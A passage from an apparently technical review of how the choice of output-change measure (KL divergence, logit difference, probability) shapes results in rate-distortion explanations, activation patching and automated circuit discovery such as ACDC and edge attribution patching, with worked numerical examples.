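Kolek and colleagues don't explain why the four measures gave similar pictures. We can infer from the formulas when to expect agreement, but the published test doesn't confirm these inferences.

The range of the measure limits how much of the input the best mask can keep. An empty mask, which keeps nothing, has no penalty and costs only its expected distortion D(0). The best mask s* cannot cost more than that:

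D(s*) + λ‖s*‖₁ ≤ D(0)

Distortion is never negative, so λ‖s*‖₁ is at most D(0). Dividing by λk gives a limit on the average value of the mask's k entries:

average value of s* ≤ D(0)/(λk)

Kolek and colleagues used values of λk between 20 and 80 for CartoonX. Squared label error is at most 1, so the best mask has an average value of at most 5% when λk = 20 and at most 1.25% when λk = 80.

The table gives the limit for λk = 20 when the network is almost certain of its original prediction. In one case, replacing everything spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 classes. In the other, it moves nearly all the probability to one wrong class and leaves one in a million for the original label.

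| Measure | D(0), even spread | Limit | D(0), one wrong class | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared label error | 1.00 | 5% | 1.00 | 5% |
| Distance from 1 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.00 | 5% |
| L2 distance | 1.00 | 5% | 1.41 | 7% |
| KL(p‖q) | 6.91 | 35% | 13.8 | 69% |

With KL divergence, the limit is 7 times larger in the first case and 14 times larger in the second. The best mask could still be small under KL divergence if a few coefficients are enough to preserve the prediction.

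Multiplying the distortion by a constant C also multiplies the limit by C. For the photographs in the framework chapter, Kolek and colleagues multiplied squared label error by 100. With that factor and λk = 20, the limit would be 500%, which is no restriction. They mention no such factor in the CartoonX paper, and the figure of 5% holds only if there was none. Readers can't calculate the limit from a paper that reports λ without the constant, or without saying whether the penalty uses the sum or the average of the mask.

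### When a mask has destroyed the prediction

The limit applies to the best possible mask, but gradient descent may stop at a different one. Where it stops depends on the slope of the measure. Of the four measures in the test, only KL(p‖q) keeps a substantial slope with respect to the original label's logit once that label's probability has fallen close to zero.

Suppose a network distinguishes dogs from wolves, and 2.5% of the components carry all the evidence and share one mask value s. The log-odds of "dog" rise linearly from −6 at s = 0 to 6 at s = 1, so the dog probability is 0.002 when everything is replaced and 0.998 for the original image. With λk = 20 and no constant multiplying the distortion, the penalty for keeping these components is 20 × 0.025 × s, or 0.5s.

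At s = 0, raising s lowers squared label error at a rate of only 0.06 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so gradient descent would leave the mask empty. It also returns to the empty mask from any starting value below 0.18, even though the sum of error and penalty is much lower at s = 0.64. With KL divergence, the distortion at s = 0 falls at a rate of 11.9, so gradient descent would start restoring the components immediately.

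CartoonX starts from a full mask, which helps it avoid this trap. The next table shows where a slow descent from s = 1 would stop, depending on what share of the components carried the evidence.

| Components with evidence | Squared label error, best s | Squared label error, descent from s = 1 | KL(p‖q), both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
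| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

The two measures give moderately different masks when the evidence is concentrated in a few components. When 20% of the components carry the evidence, squared label error produces an empty mask, but KL divergence keeps more than half of each component's value. In the 10% row, descent with squared label error stops at a mask with an average value of 5.5%, slightly above the limit for the best mask.

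The random replacements can make the difference larger. Suppose 60 of the 64 noisy images leave the dog probability at 0.95 and the other four reduce it to one in a million. These four account for 97% of the average squared label error but almost none of its slope in the dog logit, so the search would mostly improve the 60 images that are already nearly right. With KL divergence, the four failures account for 58% of the slope, so the search would do much more to correct them.

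A slope in the logits helps only if changing the mask changes the logits. In the dog and wolf example it always does, because the log-odds follow a straight line. In a real network, the logits for an image that is mostly noise might barely respond to small changes in the mask, and then KL divergence would be no better than the other measures.

### Retuning λ

If an entry of the best mask lies strictly between 0 and 1, increasing it slightly must lower the distortion at a rate of exactly λ. Otherwise, raising or lowering the entry would reduce the objective. Changing the measure changes these rates, so the same λ penalises each component more or less heavily relative to the distortion it prevents.

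In the dog and wolf example, the slope of KL divergence in the log-odds is 1/(2q(1 − q)) times the slope of squared label error, where q is the dog probability. When 2.5% of the components carried the evidence, squared label error produced a mask with q = 0.84. To get the same mask from KL divergence, we would multiply λ by 3.7. The factor rises to 7.7 for a mask with q = 0.93 and to about 50 for one with q = 0.99. No single factor converts λ from one measure to the other, because the right factor depends on how well the mask preserves the prediction. This fits with the remark by Kolek and colleagues that λ may need adjusting for different inputs.

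An easier solution is to fix the size of the mask. Fong and colleagues did this for pixel masks by setting the mask's area as a percentage of the image. Kolek and colleagues explain that this removes λ from the problem. The original definition of a rate-distortion explanation also allows this, by minimising the distortion for a given number of components. If the number of components is the same for every measure, the masks can differ only in which components they keep. With CartoonX, one could adjust λ separately for each measure until the masks have equal averages.

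The four-measure test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how λ was set. If Kolek and colleagues kept λ fixed, the similar pictures suggest that CartoonX tolerates large changes in the relative penalty for keeping a component. They do report that CartoonX is less sensitive to λ than Pixel RDE, which applies the same objective to pixels. If they retuned λ until the explanations looked reasonable, they may have removed the differences in scale between the measures. Either way, the result might not hold for pixel masks, because they tested the four measures only on CartoonX, and a pixel mask's greater sensitivity to λ could make it more sensitive to the measure too.

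### Confident and uncertain predictions

Suppose the original probability of "dog" is almost 1. Squared label error is then about (1 − q_c)², the distance from 1 is 1 − q_c, and KL(p‖q) is about −ln q_c, so all three fall whenever q_c rises. L2 distance is about 1 to 1.41 times (1 − q_c), depending on how the rest of the probability is spread. If each mask produced only one perturbed image and all masks were the same size, the four measures would rank the masks almost identically.

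Averaging over many noisy images weakens this agreement, because KL divergence gives more weight to the worst failures. But if most noisy images either preserve the prediction or destroy it, the three bounded measures all depend mainly on how often they destroy it, as in Macdonald and colleagues' example of a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. The published test may therefore have shown little difference because the network was confident about the images in the figure.

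For an uncertain prediction, the measures can prefer different masks even when λ plays no part. Suppose the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.52 for dog, 0.45 for wolf and 0.03 for cat, and we compare three masks of the same size:

| Mask | Dog, wolf, cat | Squared label error | Distance from 1 | L2 distance | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps evidence for dog and wolf | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
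| Keeps only evidence for dog | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.2025 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Turns the wolf into a cat | 0.52, 0.03, 0.45 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 1.14 |

The mask that keeps the evidence for both animals scores best under L2 distance and KL divergence. The mask that removes the wolf scores best under the distance from 1. The mask that turns the wolf into a cat scores slightly better than the other two under squared label error, because that measure uses only the dog's probability.

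Kolek and colleagues recommend CartoonX particularly for misclassifications, and networks are often less confident when they are wrong. In one of their examples, the network classifies a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the CartoonX picture the man appears to be holding a baby, so the network may associate diapers with the way people hold babies. Suppose the network had given "diaper" a probability of only 0.3. Minimising squared label error would favour a simplified picture that keeps the probability at 0.3, whereas minimising the distance from 1 would favour a picture that the network classifies as a diaper with much more confidence. The second picture could make the baby look far more important to the original mistake than it was.

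## Activation patching in language models

Researchers using activation patching may patch hundreds of parts of a model one at a time and then study only those with the largest effects, so the choice of output-change measure affects which parts they study. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, applied three measures to the same patches and found that which parts appeared to matter could depend on the measure.

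### Three runs and three patching effects

In the earlier example of capital cities, the clean run uses the prompt "The capital of France is", and its activations are stored. The corrupted run uses "The capital of Italy is". The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with the corresponding one stored from the clean run.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, as here. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent the key words.

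The patching effect compares the patched run with the corrupted run. Let r be the clean answer (Paris), r′ the corrupted answer (Rome), and LD the logit of r minus the logit of r′. The effect is then one of these:

- Probability: P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)
- Normalised logit difference: (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)
- KL divergence: KL(P_clean‖P_corrupted) − KL(P_clean‖P_patched)

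All three are positive when the patch moves the output towards the clean run. The normalised logit difference is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean value.

Suppose the logits for Paris and Rome are 5 and 1 in the clean run, and 1 and 5 in the corrupted run. Another 50,000 tokens share the remaining probability equally, and their combined probability equals that of a single token with a logit of 2. A patch changes the logits for Paris and Rome to 3 and 4. Its effect is 0.228 by probability, 0.375 by normalised logit difference and 2.51 by KL divergence. These are 25%, 38% and 68% of the distance between the corrupted and clean runs on each measure. A claim that a component "restores 68% of the behaviour" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

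### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues proposed that language models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda re-examined this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt is about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the other is about which city the Kinkakuji Temple is in. On the clean prompts, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 49%, and the average logit difference was 6.85.

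They patched the MLP layers, which process each token separately, in groups of five adjacent layers at every token position. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

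With token replacement, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only about a fifth more important when measured by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, which of the two ranks first depends on the measure.

The softmax could produce a gap like this. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and the logit difference is −6.85 in the corrupted run and 6.85 in the clean run. A patch that restores half of this distance raises the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, while one that restores a quarter raises it only to 0.03. The first effect is twice as large by logit difference but 16 times as large by probability, so a moderate peak looks sharp when measured by probability.

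Nobody knows the true ratio, so the experiment cannot show which measure is right, but it shows that the evidence for Meng and colleagues' proposal depends partly on the use of probability. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with groups of three and ten layers, and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

### The probability floor

The second experiment used a task whose circuit Wang and colleagues had already mapped. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". The circuit is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Two of these heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), work against the correct answer.

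Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes John the correct answer, and patched each head in turn on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected five helpful heads and the two harmful ones. Probability detected all of these except head 11.10.

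Mary's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, and a probability cannot fall below 0, so no effect could be lower than −0.03. The effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the detection threshold was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To be detected, a harmful head would have had to cut Mary's probability to less than a tenth of its corrupted value. Head 11.10 went undetected because its effect was only −0.022, even though it cut the probability from 0.03 to about 0.008.

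This limit does not apply to helpful heads. If Mary's probability starts at 0.03, a head that divides her odds by 4 scores −0.022, the same as head 11.10, while a head that multiplies them by 4 scores +0.080, more than twice the upper threshold of 0.033.

A stronger corruption lowers the starting probability further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones ("Alice and Bob … Carol"), the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They could still detect both harmful heads using logit difference, but neither using probability.

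With Gaussian noise, the probability of Mary was 0.13, high enough for the probability metric to detect both harmful heads. But head 0.10 also appeared harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts this head's normal behaviour, because its input comes directly from the altered words.

Another option, which Zhang and Nanda did not test, is to patch corrupted activations into the clean run. The probability of "Mary" in the clean run is 0.48, so disabling a harmful head could raise it by up to 0.52. This would help less with a more confident model, whose clean probability has little room to rise.

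The table shows how many heads each measure detected with token replacement, in the name task and in a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year:

| Task and altered words | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, second "John" | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 1 harmful | 5 helpful, 2 harmful |
| Names, first "John" and "Mary" | 3 helpful, 2 harmful | 1 helpful | 3 helpful |
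| Later year | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 harmful |

KL divergence did not detect either harmful head when the first two names changed, so it is not a reliable substitute for logit difference for finding harmful components. Zhang and Nanda do not explain this result.

A measure that detects more components does not always give a more accurate result. In the year task, earlier studies with more detailed methods had found four of the helpful heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected all four, but each also flagged one head outside that group. Probability missed one of the four. The measures agreed most on the strongest components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, all three detected the same two heads, which usually had the largest effects.

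For the year task, Zhang and Nanda computed the "logit difference" by summing the logits of all later years and subtracting the sum for all earlier ones. Unlike a difference between two logits, this score can change when no probability does. For 1745, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 9 and leave every probability the same. Averaging the logits in each group would prevent this. *Beyond Patching* (2026) instead subtracts the total probability of the wrong years from that of the right ones.

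### The case for logit difference

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) base their argument for logit difference on how transformers compute logits. Each attention head and MLP layer adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Apart from a normalisation step, this computation is linear. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John, whatever the other heads contribute.

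The same head's effect on probability depends on the starting point. If it adds 2 to a logit, it multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.0016 to 0.0117, a gain of 1 percentage point, but raises 0.135 to 0.536, a gain of 40 points. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge exceptions to the argument, such as a component whose own output depends on the logit difference so far. The argument also applies most directly to what a component writes into the residual stream, since later layers can respond nonlinearly to a patch.

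Their other argument is that logit difference lets us choose what to ignore. For example, it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name, but not choose between Mary and John.

We can compare the measures on several patches to the corrupted run in the France and Italy example, where Paris and Rome start with logits of 1 and 5:

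| Effect of the patch | Normalised logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris rises by 2, Rome falls by 1 | 0.375 | 0.228 | 2.66 | 2.51 |
| Paris rises by 2 | 0.25 | 0.097 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Paris falls by 2 | −0.25 | −0.015 | −1.99 | −1.86 |
| Paris and Rome both rise by 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| All tokens become equally likely | 0.5 | −0.017 | −6.75 | −6.36 |

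Raising the logit for Paris by 2 and lowering it by 2 change the logit difference by equal and opposite amounts. The changes in log-probability and KL divergence are also nearly equal and opposite, but the increase changes the probability of Paris more than six times as much as the decrease does.

When a patch raises the logits of both Paris and Rome by 2, the logit of Paris alone would show an effect of 2. The probability and log-probability of Paris hardly change, but only because Rome already has most of the probability. If other tokens had most of it, the same patch could multiply the probability of Paris by up to 7.4.

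### When damage looks like recovery

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of logit difference. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely has destroyed the model's output, yet it gets the highest score in the logit difference column. In the corrupted run, Rome has a much higher logit than the clean run's answer, so anything that narrows this gap moves the logit difference towards its clean value. The other three measures all give the patch a negative score.

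Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both answers' values and the gap between them for patches in Qwen3-4B. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), restoring part of one head's output in a Gemma 3 model raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028. About four fifths of the change in the gap therefore came from the original answer's higher log-probability, which general damage to the model would not produce.

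Another check is to compare a patch's score with the scores of random patches. In the same paper, restoring five selected heads in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model closed 29.5% of the gap, while restoring random sets of heads closed 12.0%. In the main experiment, which used a different model, the figures were 21.4% and 2.1%. A score of 12% would therefore match the random baseline in the Gemma model but far exceed it in the main experiment.

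A third safeguard requires the two answers to keep a minimum share of the probability. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied prompts such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. They counted a patch as switching the answer only if "dog" and "cat" still had a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this rule, patching in a random vector switched the answer in only about 2% of cases in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

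### Rank, accuracy and log-probability

Rank and accuracy are discrete measures that change only when the correct answer overtakes another token. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against them for exploratory patching, which aims to find components that contribute a little. Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run, and patching each of three heads would add 1.5. Patching any one of them leaves the wrong answer ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. If we have already patched two, patching the third raises the difference from −1 to 0.5, and the whole change in accuracy appears to come from that head.

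Discrete measures are better suited to confirming a proposed circuit, where the question is whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda expect all measures to agree at that stage. Thavarasa and Sukumar measured how often patching one middle layer switched the model's answer. The switch rate was 96% to 100% when the patch came from a prompt with a number below 5, but at most 2% when it came from a prompt with "dog" and "cat" exchanged. The layer therefore encoded whether the condition was true, not which word to output.

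When several layers have switch rates near 100%, the rate cannot show which layer matters most. Thavarasa and Sukumar planned in advance to test the layer with the highest rate. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was at least 95% across a range of layers, so one or two prompts could determine their choice. For the Tamil prompts, the chosen layer narrowly failed another of their criteria, scoring 0.57 when it needed 0.6. An earlier layer passed in all six languages. A continuous measure can distinguish between layers that all switch the answer.

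Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a broadly good measure, with three weaknesses. First, it levels off once the correct answer is the model's top guess. With two possible answers, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 adds 4.7 to the logit difference but only 0.1 to the log-probability. Second, it doesn't distinguish a component that raises both names from one that raises only Mary. Third, it doesn't show whether Mary's probability rose because Mary's logit rose or because other logits fell.

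Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the measures with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability. Log-probability and probability then level off. Rank changes almost only around layer 15, where the correct answer moves above the last remaining alternatives. They suggest computing many measures, since each takes very little computation compared with running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the results conflict.

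### Reasons to read probabilities too

Logit difference does not measure how likely the model is to produce either answer. A logit difference of 2 corresponds to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 if no other token is likely, but 0.088 and 0.012 if other tokens hold 90% of the probability.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) used both logits and probabilities to study how models with up to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. They agree that logits are better for finding components that demote an answer, but give three reasons for using probabilities as well. Probabilities indicate how an answer ranks against the whole vocabulary, and so whether the model would output it. They also allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and they distinguish a change in one answer's logit from a shift in every logit.

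The strongest reason to report probabilities is to check that the answers are still plausible outputs, which logit difference does not show. Logit difference also depends on the scale of the logits, but normalising it reduces this problem, because multiplying every logit in the clean, corrupted and patched runs by the same number leaves the normalised value unchanged. Sensitivity to a uniform shift in the logits is an argument only against using a single logit, since the shift cancels in the difference.

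For similar reasons, *Beyond Patching* reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities alongside their logit difference. The probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, and it shrinks when probability shifts from both answers to other tokens. But like a single probability, it depends on the starting point.

Dividing a change in probability by its starting value is a poor way to deal with the floor at zero. Stolfo and colleagues did this in a study of arithmetic. Zhang and Nanda found that the starting value, the probability on the corrupted input, was often tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

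### Many alternatives, long answers and small gaps

Logit difference requires a wrong answer for comparison, and some tasks have several wrong answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternatives from the logit of the model's original answer. If a patch only adds 3 to the logit of one alternative, this score falls by just 1/3, even if that alternative becomes the top answer. The paper also reports how often the first token changes, which would reveal such a case. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) likewise uses both a comparison against the average option and a check of whether the correct option ranks first.

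Answers longer than one token need a different formula. If 120 and 125 start with the same token, for example, that token cannot distinguish them. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values from bar charts, sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer and takes the difference between the sums.

Normalisation can inflate a patch's score when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference. If their logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a patch that adds 0.5 scores 5, where 1 means full restoration. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes such pairs, which left 229 of 256 in one task. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) averages the logit differences over prompts before dividing, so one small gap has much less influence.

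### Evidence from newer models

Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 models (2019), GPT-J (2021) and a four-layer model, and they list the limit of 6 billion parameters as a weakness of their study. The ratios of 4.33 and 1.22 may be quite different in a current model. The floor applies to a model of any size because probability cannot fall below zero. It could matter more in a more confident model, which would give the original answer less probability after corruption.

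Later papers have compared some measures on newer models, but they have not compared probability with logit difference, which is the central comparison. Gidi and colleagues studied verb agreement in 29 languages with models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They changed the pronoun in a prompt, patched each attention head, and tested whether the same heads mattered in different languages. The heads looked more alike across languages when the researchers used the normalised logit difference between two verb forms instead of the logit of the correct form alone.

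Dividing all the scores for one language by the same number does not affect a correlation, so the improvement must come from subtracting the other verb form, not from normalisation. Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share the mechanism for choosing a verb ending more than the mechanisms for predicting the verb in general. Another possible explanation is that the single logit also picks up shifts in many logits at once, which add noise to the comparison. Under either explanation, the result supports Heimersheim and Nanda's argument that a difference isolates the behaviour of interest. The choice of metric had little effect on where the top heads directed their attention. In languages that conjugate verbs, the share going to the pronoun was 28.8% with the logit difference and 29.1% with the single logit.

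Two other papers found that the measure made little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared heat maps of Llama-3.1-8B visually on one task, and they looked nearly identical whether the score was KL divergence or similarity to a chosen internal vector. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared the logit of the correct answer, the logit of the corrupted answer and the difference between them, and found no significant difference in the flow of information. None of these three measures is a probability, so the comparison could not reveal any effect of probability's floor at zero.

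Researchers still use probability, including on much larger models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads in Llama-3.1-70B by their estimated effect on the correct answer's probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses the change in probability to find heads that help a model infer a relationship, such as opposites, from examples in the prompt. The floor at zero matters less for that purpose, because the search is for heads that raise the correct answer's probability. But if that probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run, the same scores cannot rule out heads that lower it.

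## Automated circuit search

A circuit specifies which components pass information to which others, so a list of important attention heads does not fully describe it. GPT-2 small has almost 33,000 such connections, too many to patch and inspect by hand. An automated search tests them in turn and keeps or removes each one based on the output-change measure, so the resulting circuit depends directly on that measure.

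### How ACDC removes connections

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which researchers still use. ACDC treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs to the residual stream, so an edge is one component's contribution to a later component's input. To remove an edge, ACDC replaces that contribution with its value on a corrupted prompt.

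The search works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and take the edges leading into it one at a time.
3. Remove an edge and compute KL(p‖q), where p is the full model's output distribution and q is that of the remaining graph, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the removal raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
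5. Move back to earlier components and repeat until no edges are left to test.

Step 4 compares each removal with the current graph, not the full model, so small losses can accumulate. With τ = 0.0575, removing 100 edges could raise the KL divergence by almost 5.75. The order of the tests can also change the result, as it did in one of the tasks.

With that threshold, ACDC kept nine heads for the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". All nine belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. But ACDC left out heads 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the correct answer.

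### Harmful components

Wang and colleagues had measured this task by logit difference. Suppose ACDC did the same, and removed an edge whenever this lowered the logit difference by less than τ. Removing a harmful head raises the logit difference, so the search would discard it at any threshold. (The general rule printed in the ACDC paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would discard the useful edges instead. The KL version is correct.)

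A circuit found by automated search can perform the task better than the model it is meant to explain. Conmy and colleagues found circuits with logit differences above 15 on the name task, compared with 4.11 for the full model. They prefer KL divergence mainly for this reason, since it is lowest when the circuit's output matches the model's. KL divergence also doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison.

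"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" considers two ways to keep using logit difference. The first measures how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and a head contributes 0.8. If the circuit's logit difference is 5 when the search reaches the head, removing the head lowers it to 4.2, which is closer to 4, so the search discards the head. If it is 3.5, removing the head lowers it to 2.7, which is further from 4, so the search may keep the head. The result therefore depends on when the search reaches the head. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so a search can easily cross the model's value.

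The second option keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. This keeps harmful heads in the circuit, but on the name task it matched the known circuit even less closely than plain logit difference did.

With KL divergence, ACDC should also keep harmful heads, because removing one moves the output away from the full model's. However, it recovered them only at a much lower threshold of 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges, including some from heads outside the published circuit.

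A model with two possible answers shows why the threshold has to be so low. Suppose its logit difference is 4, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.982. Removing a head that contributes +3 raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.241. Removing a head that contributes −3 raises it only to 0.037, because the probability had little room to rise. With a threshold of 0.0575, the search keeps the first head and discards the second, while with 0.00398 it keeps both.

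Minimising KL divergence can even lead a search to remove a harmful head. If earlier removals have lowered the logit difference from 4 to 3, removing a head that contributes −1 restores it to 4, and the KL divergence from the original prediction falls from 0.012 to 0. Using a distance therefore prevents a circuit from greatly outperforming the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit includes the components that reduce the model's performance.

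### KL divergence and task-specific measures

Conmy and colleagues ran three search methods with KL divergence and again with each task's own measure. Besides ACDC, they used subnetwork probing, which learns a mask by gradient descent, and head importance scores, which rank components by a gradient. They varied how many edges each method kept and compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect agreement:

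| Task and its own measure | ACDC: KL / own | Subnetwork probing: KL / own | Head importance: KL / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, logit difference | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.789 / 0.836 |
| Later year, probability difference | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.693 / 0.706 |
| Python documentation, logit difference | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

KL divergence made ACDC much better on the first two tasks. On the third, the paper's text says the task's own measure worked better, but its figures slightly favour KL. For the other two methods, the task's own measure did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by very little. The case for KL divergence therefore comes mostly from ACDC. This may be because ACDC never reconsiders a removal, so it can keep discarding harmful components until the circuit outperforms the model.

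ACDC can also find a good circuit at some thresholds even when the area is low. With probability difference and one threshold, it kept 68 edges for the year task, all of them in the circuit found by hand. The score of 0.461 covers all thresholds, and the researchers joined the points on each curve pessimistically.

Agreement with a circuit found by hand is also different from faithfulness. On the Python task, the full model has a mean logit difference of 0.48:

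| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The first ACDC circuit closely matches the one found by hand, but both favour the wrong answer on average. Searching by logit difference produced a more faithful circuit by both measures, though it also kept more edges. The two thresholds of 0.095 and 0.067 can't be compared directly, because one is in KL divergence and the other in logits. A fair comparison between measures would hold the number of edges fixed, as with the masks in rate-distortion explanations.

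### Estimating removals from gradients

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and some of the larger runs on GPT-2 small took several hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score of an edge as

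(a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

Here a is the sending component's activation, and g is the gradient of the output-change measure with respect to the receiving component's input, calculated on the clean prompt. The score assumes that this gradient stays constant as the activation changes.

That assumption fails completely for KL divergence, because its gradient in the logits is zero at the unperturbed output. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to every activation is also zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero. In the two-answer model, removing the head that contributes +3 changes the logit difference by 3. EAP estimates this correctly, but it estimates the change in KL divergence as 0, when the true value is 0.241.

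A measure with a nonzero slope at the clean output, such as logit difference, avoids the problem. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. KL divergence can have a nonzero slope at all of these points except the clean prompt itself.

The choice of points matters when there are few of them. The formula given by Seth and colleagues includes the clean end but not the corrupted end. The one in Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, does the reverse. If we apply both to the head that contributes +3 and change nothing else, they give these estimates of the change in KL divergence:

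| Number of points | Including the clean end | Including the corrupted end | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.241 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.241 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.241 |

In a real network, the estimate is less direct because Wu and colleagues move the whole input from corrupted to clean, so the other edges have also changed at each point along the way. The score therefore isn't strictly an estimate of the effect of patching one edge and leaving the others alone.

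They also write the single-gradient method with the gradient taken at the corrupted end, where KL divergence generally has a nonzero gradient. Two papers could therefore both report "EAP with KL divergence" even though one version scores every edge zero and the other doesn't. Anyone who combines EAP with KL divergence should state where they took the gradient.

Some published results are hard to interpret for this reason. Conmy and colleagues' formula for head importance uses the gradient on the clean prompt, so it should give zero for every component under KL divergence. But the rankings had areas under the curve of 0.69 to 0.81. Either the calculation differed from the formula, or the ranking came from rounding errors.

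In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both EAP and EAP-IG with KL divergence on ten small synthetic models. EAP's circuits reproduced the model's answers less often than EAP-IG's on all ten tasks, averaging 26% compared with 100% on the worst task. This is consistent with KL divergence giving EAP a poor signal, but EAP still averaged above 95% on eight tasks, so its edge scores can't all have been zero.

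### Misranking among finished circuits

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a measure could be used to pick the better of two finished circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models (three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model) and the ten synthetic models, whose mechanisms are known. They compared only circuits of the same size for the same task.

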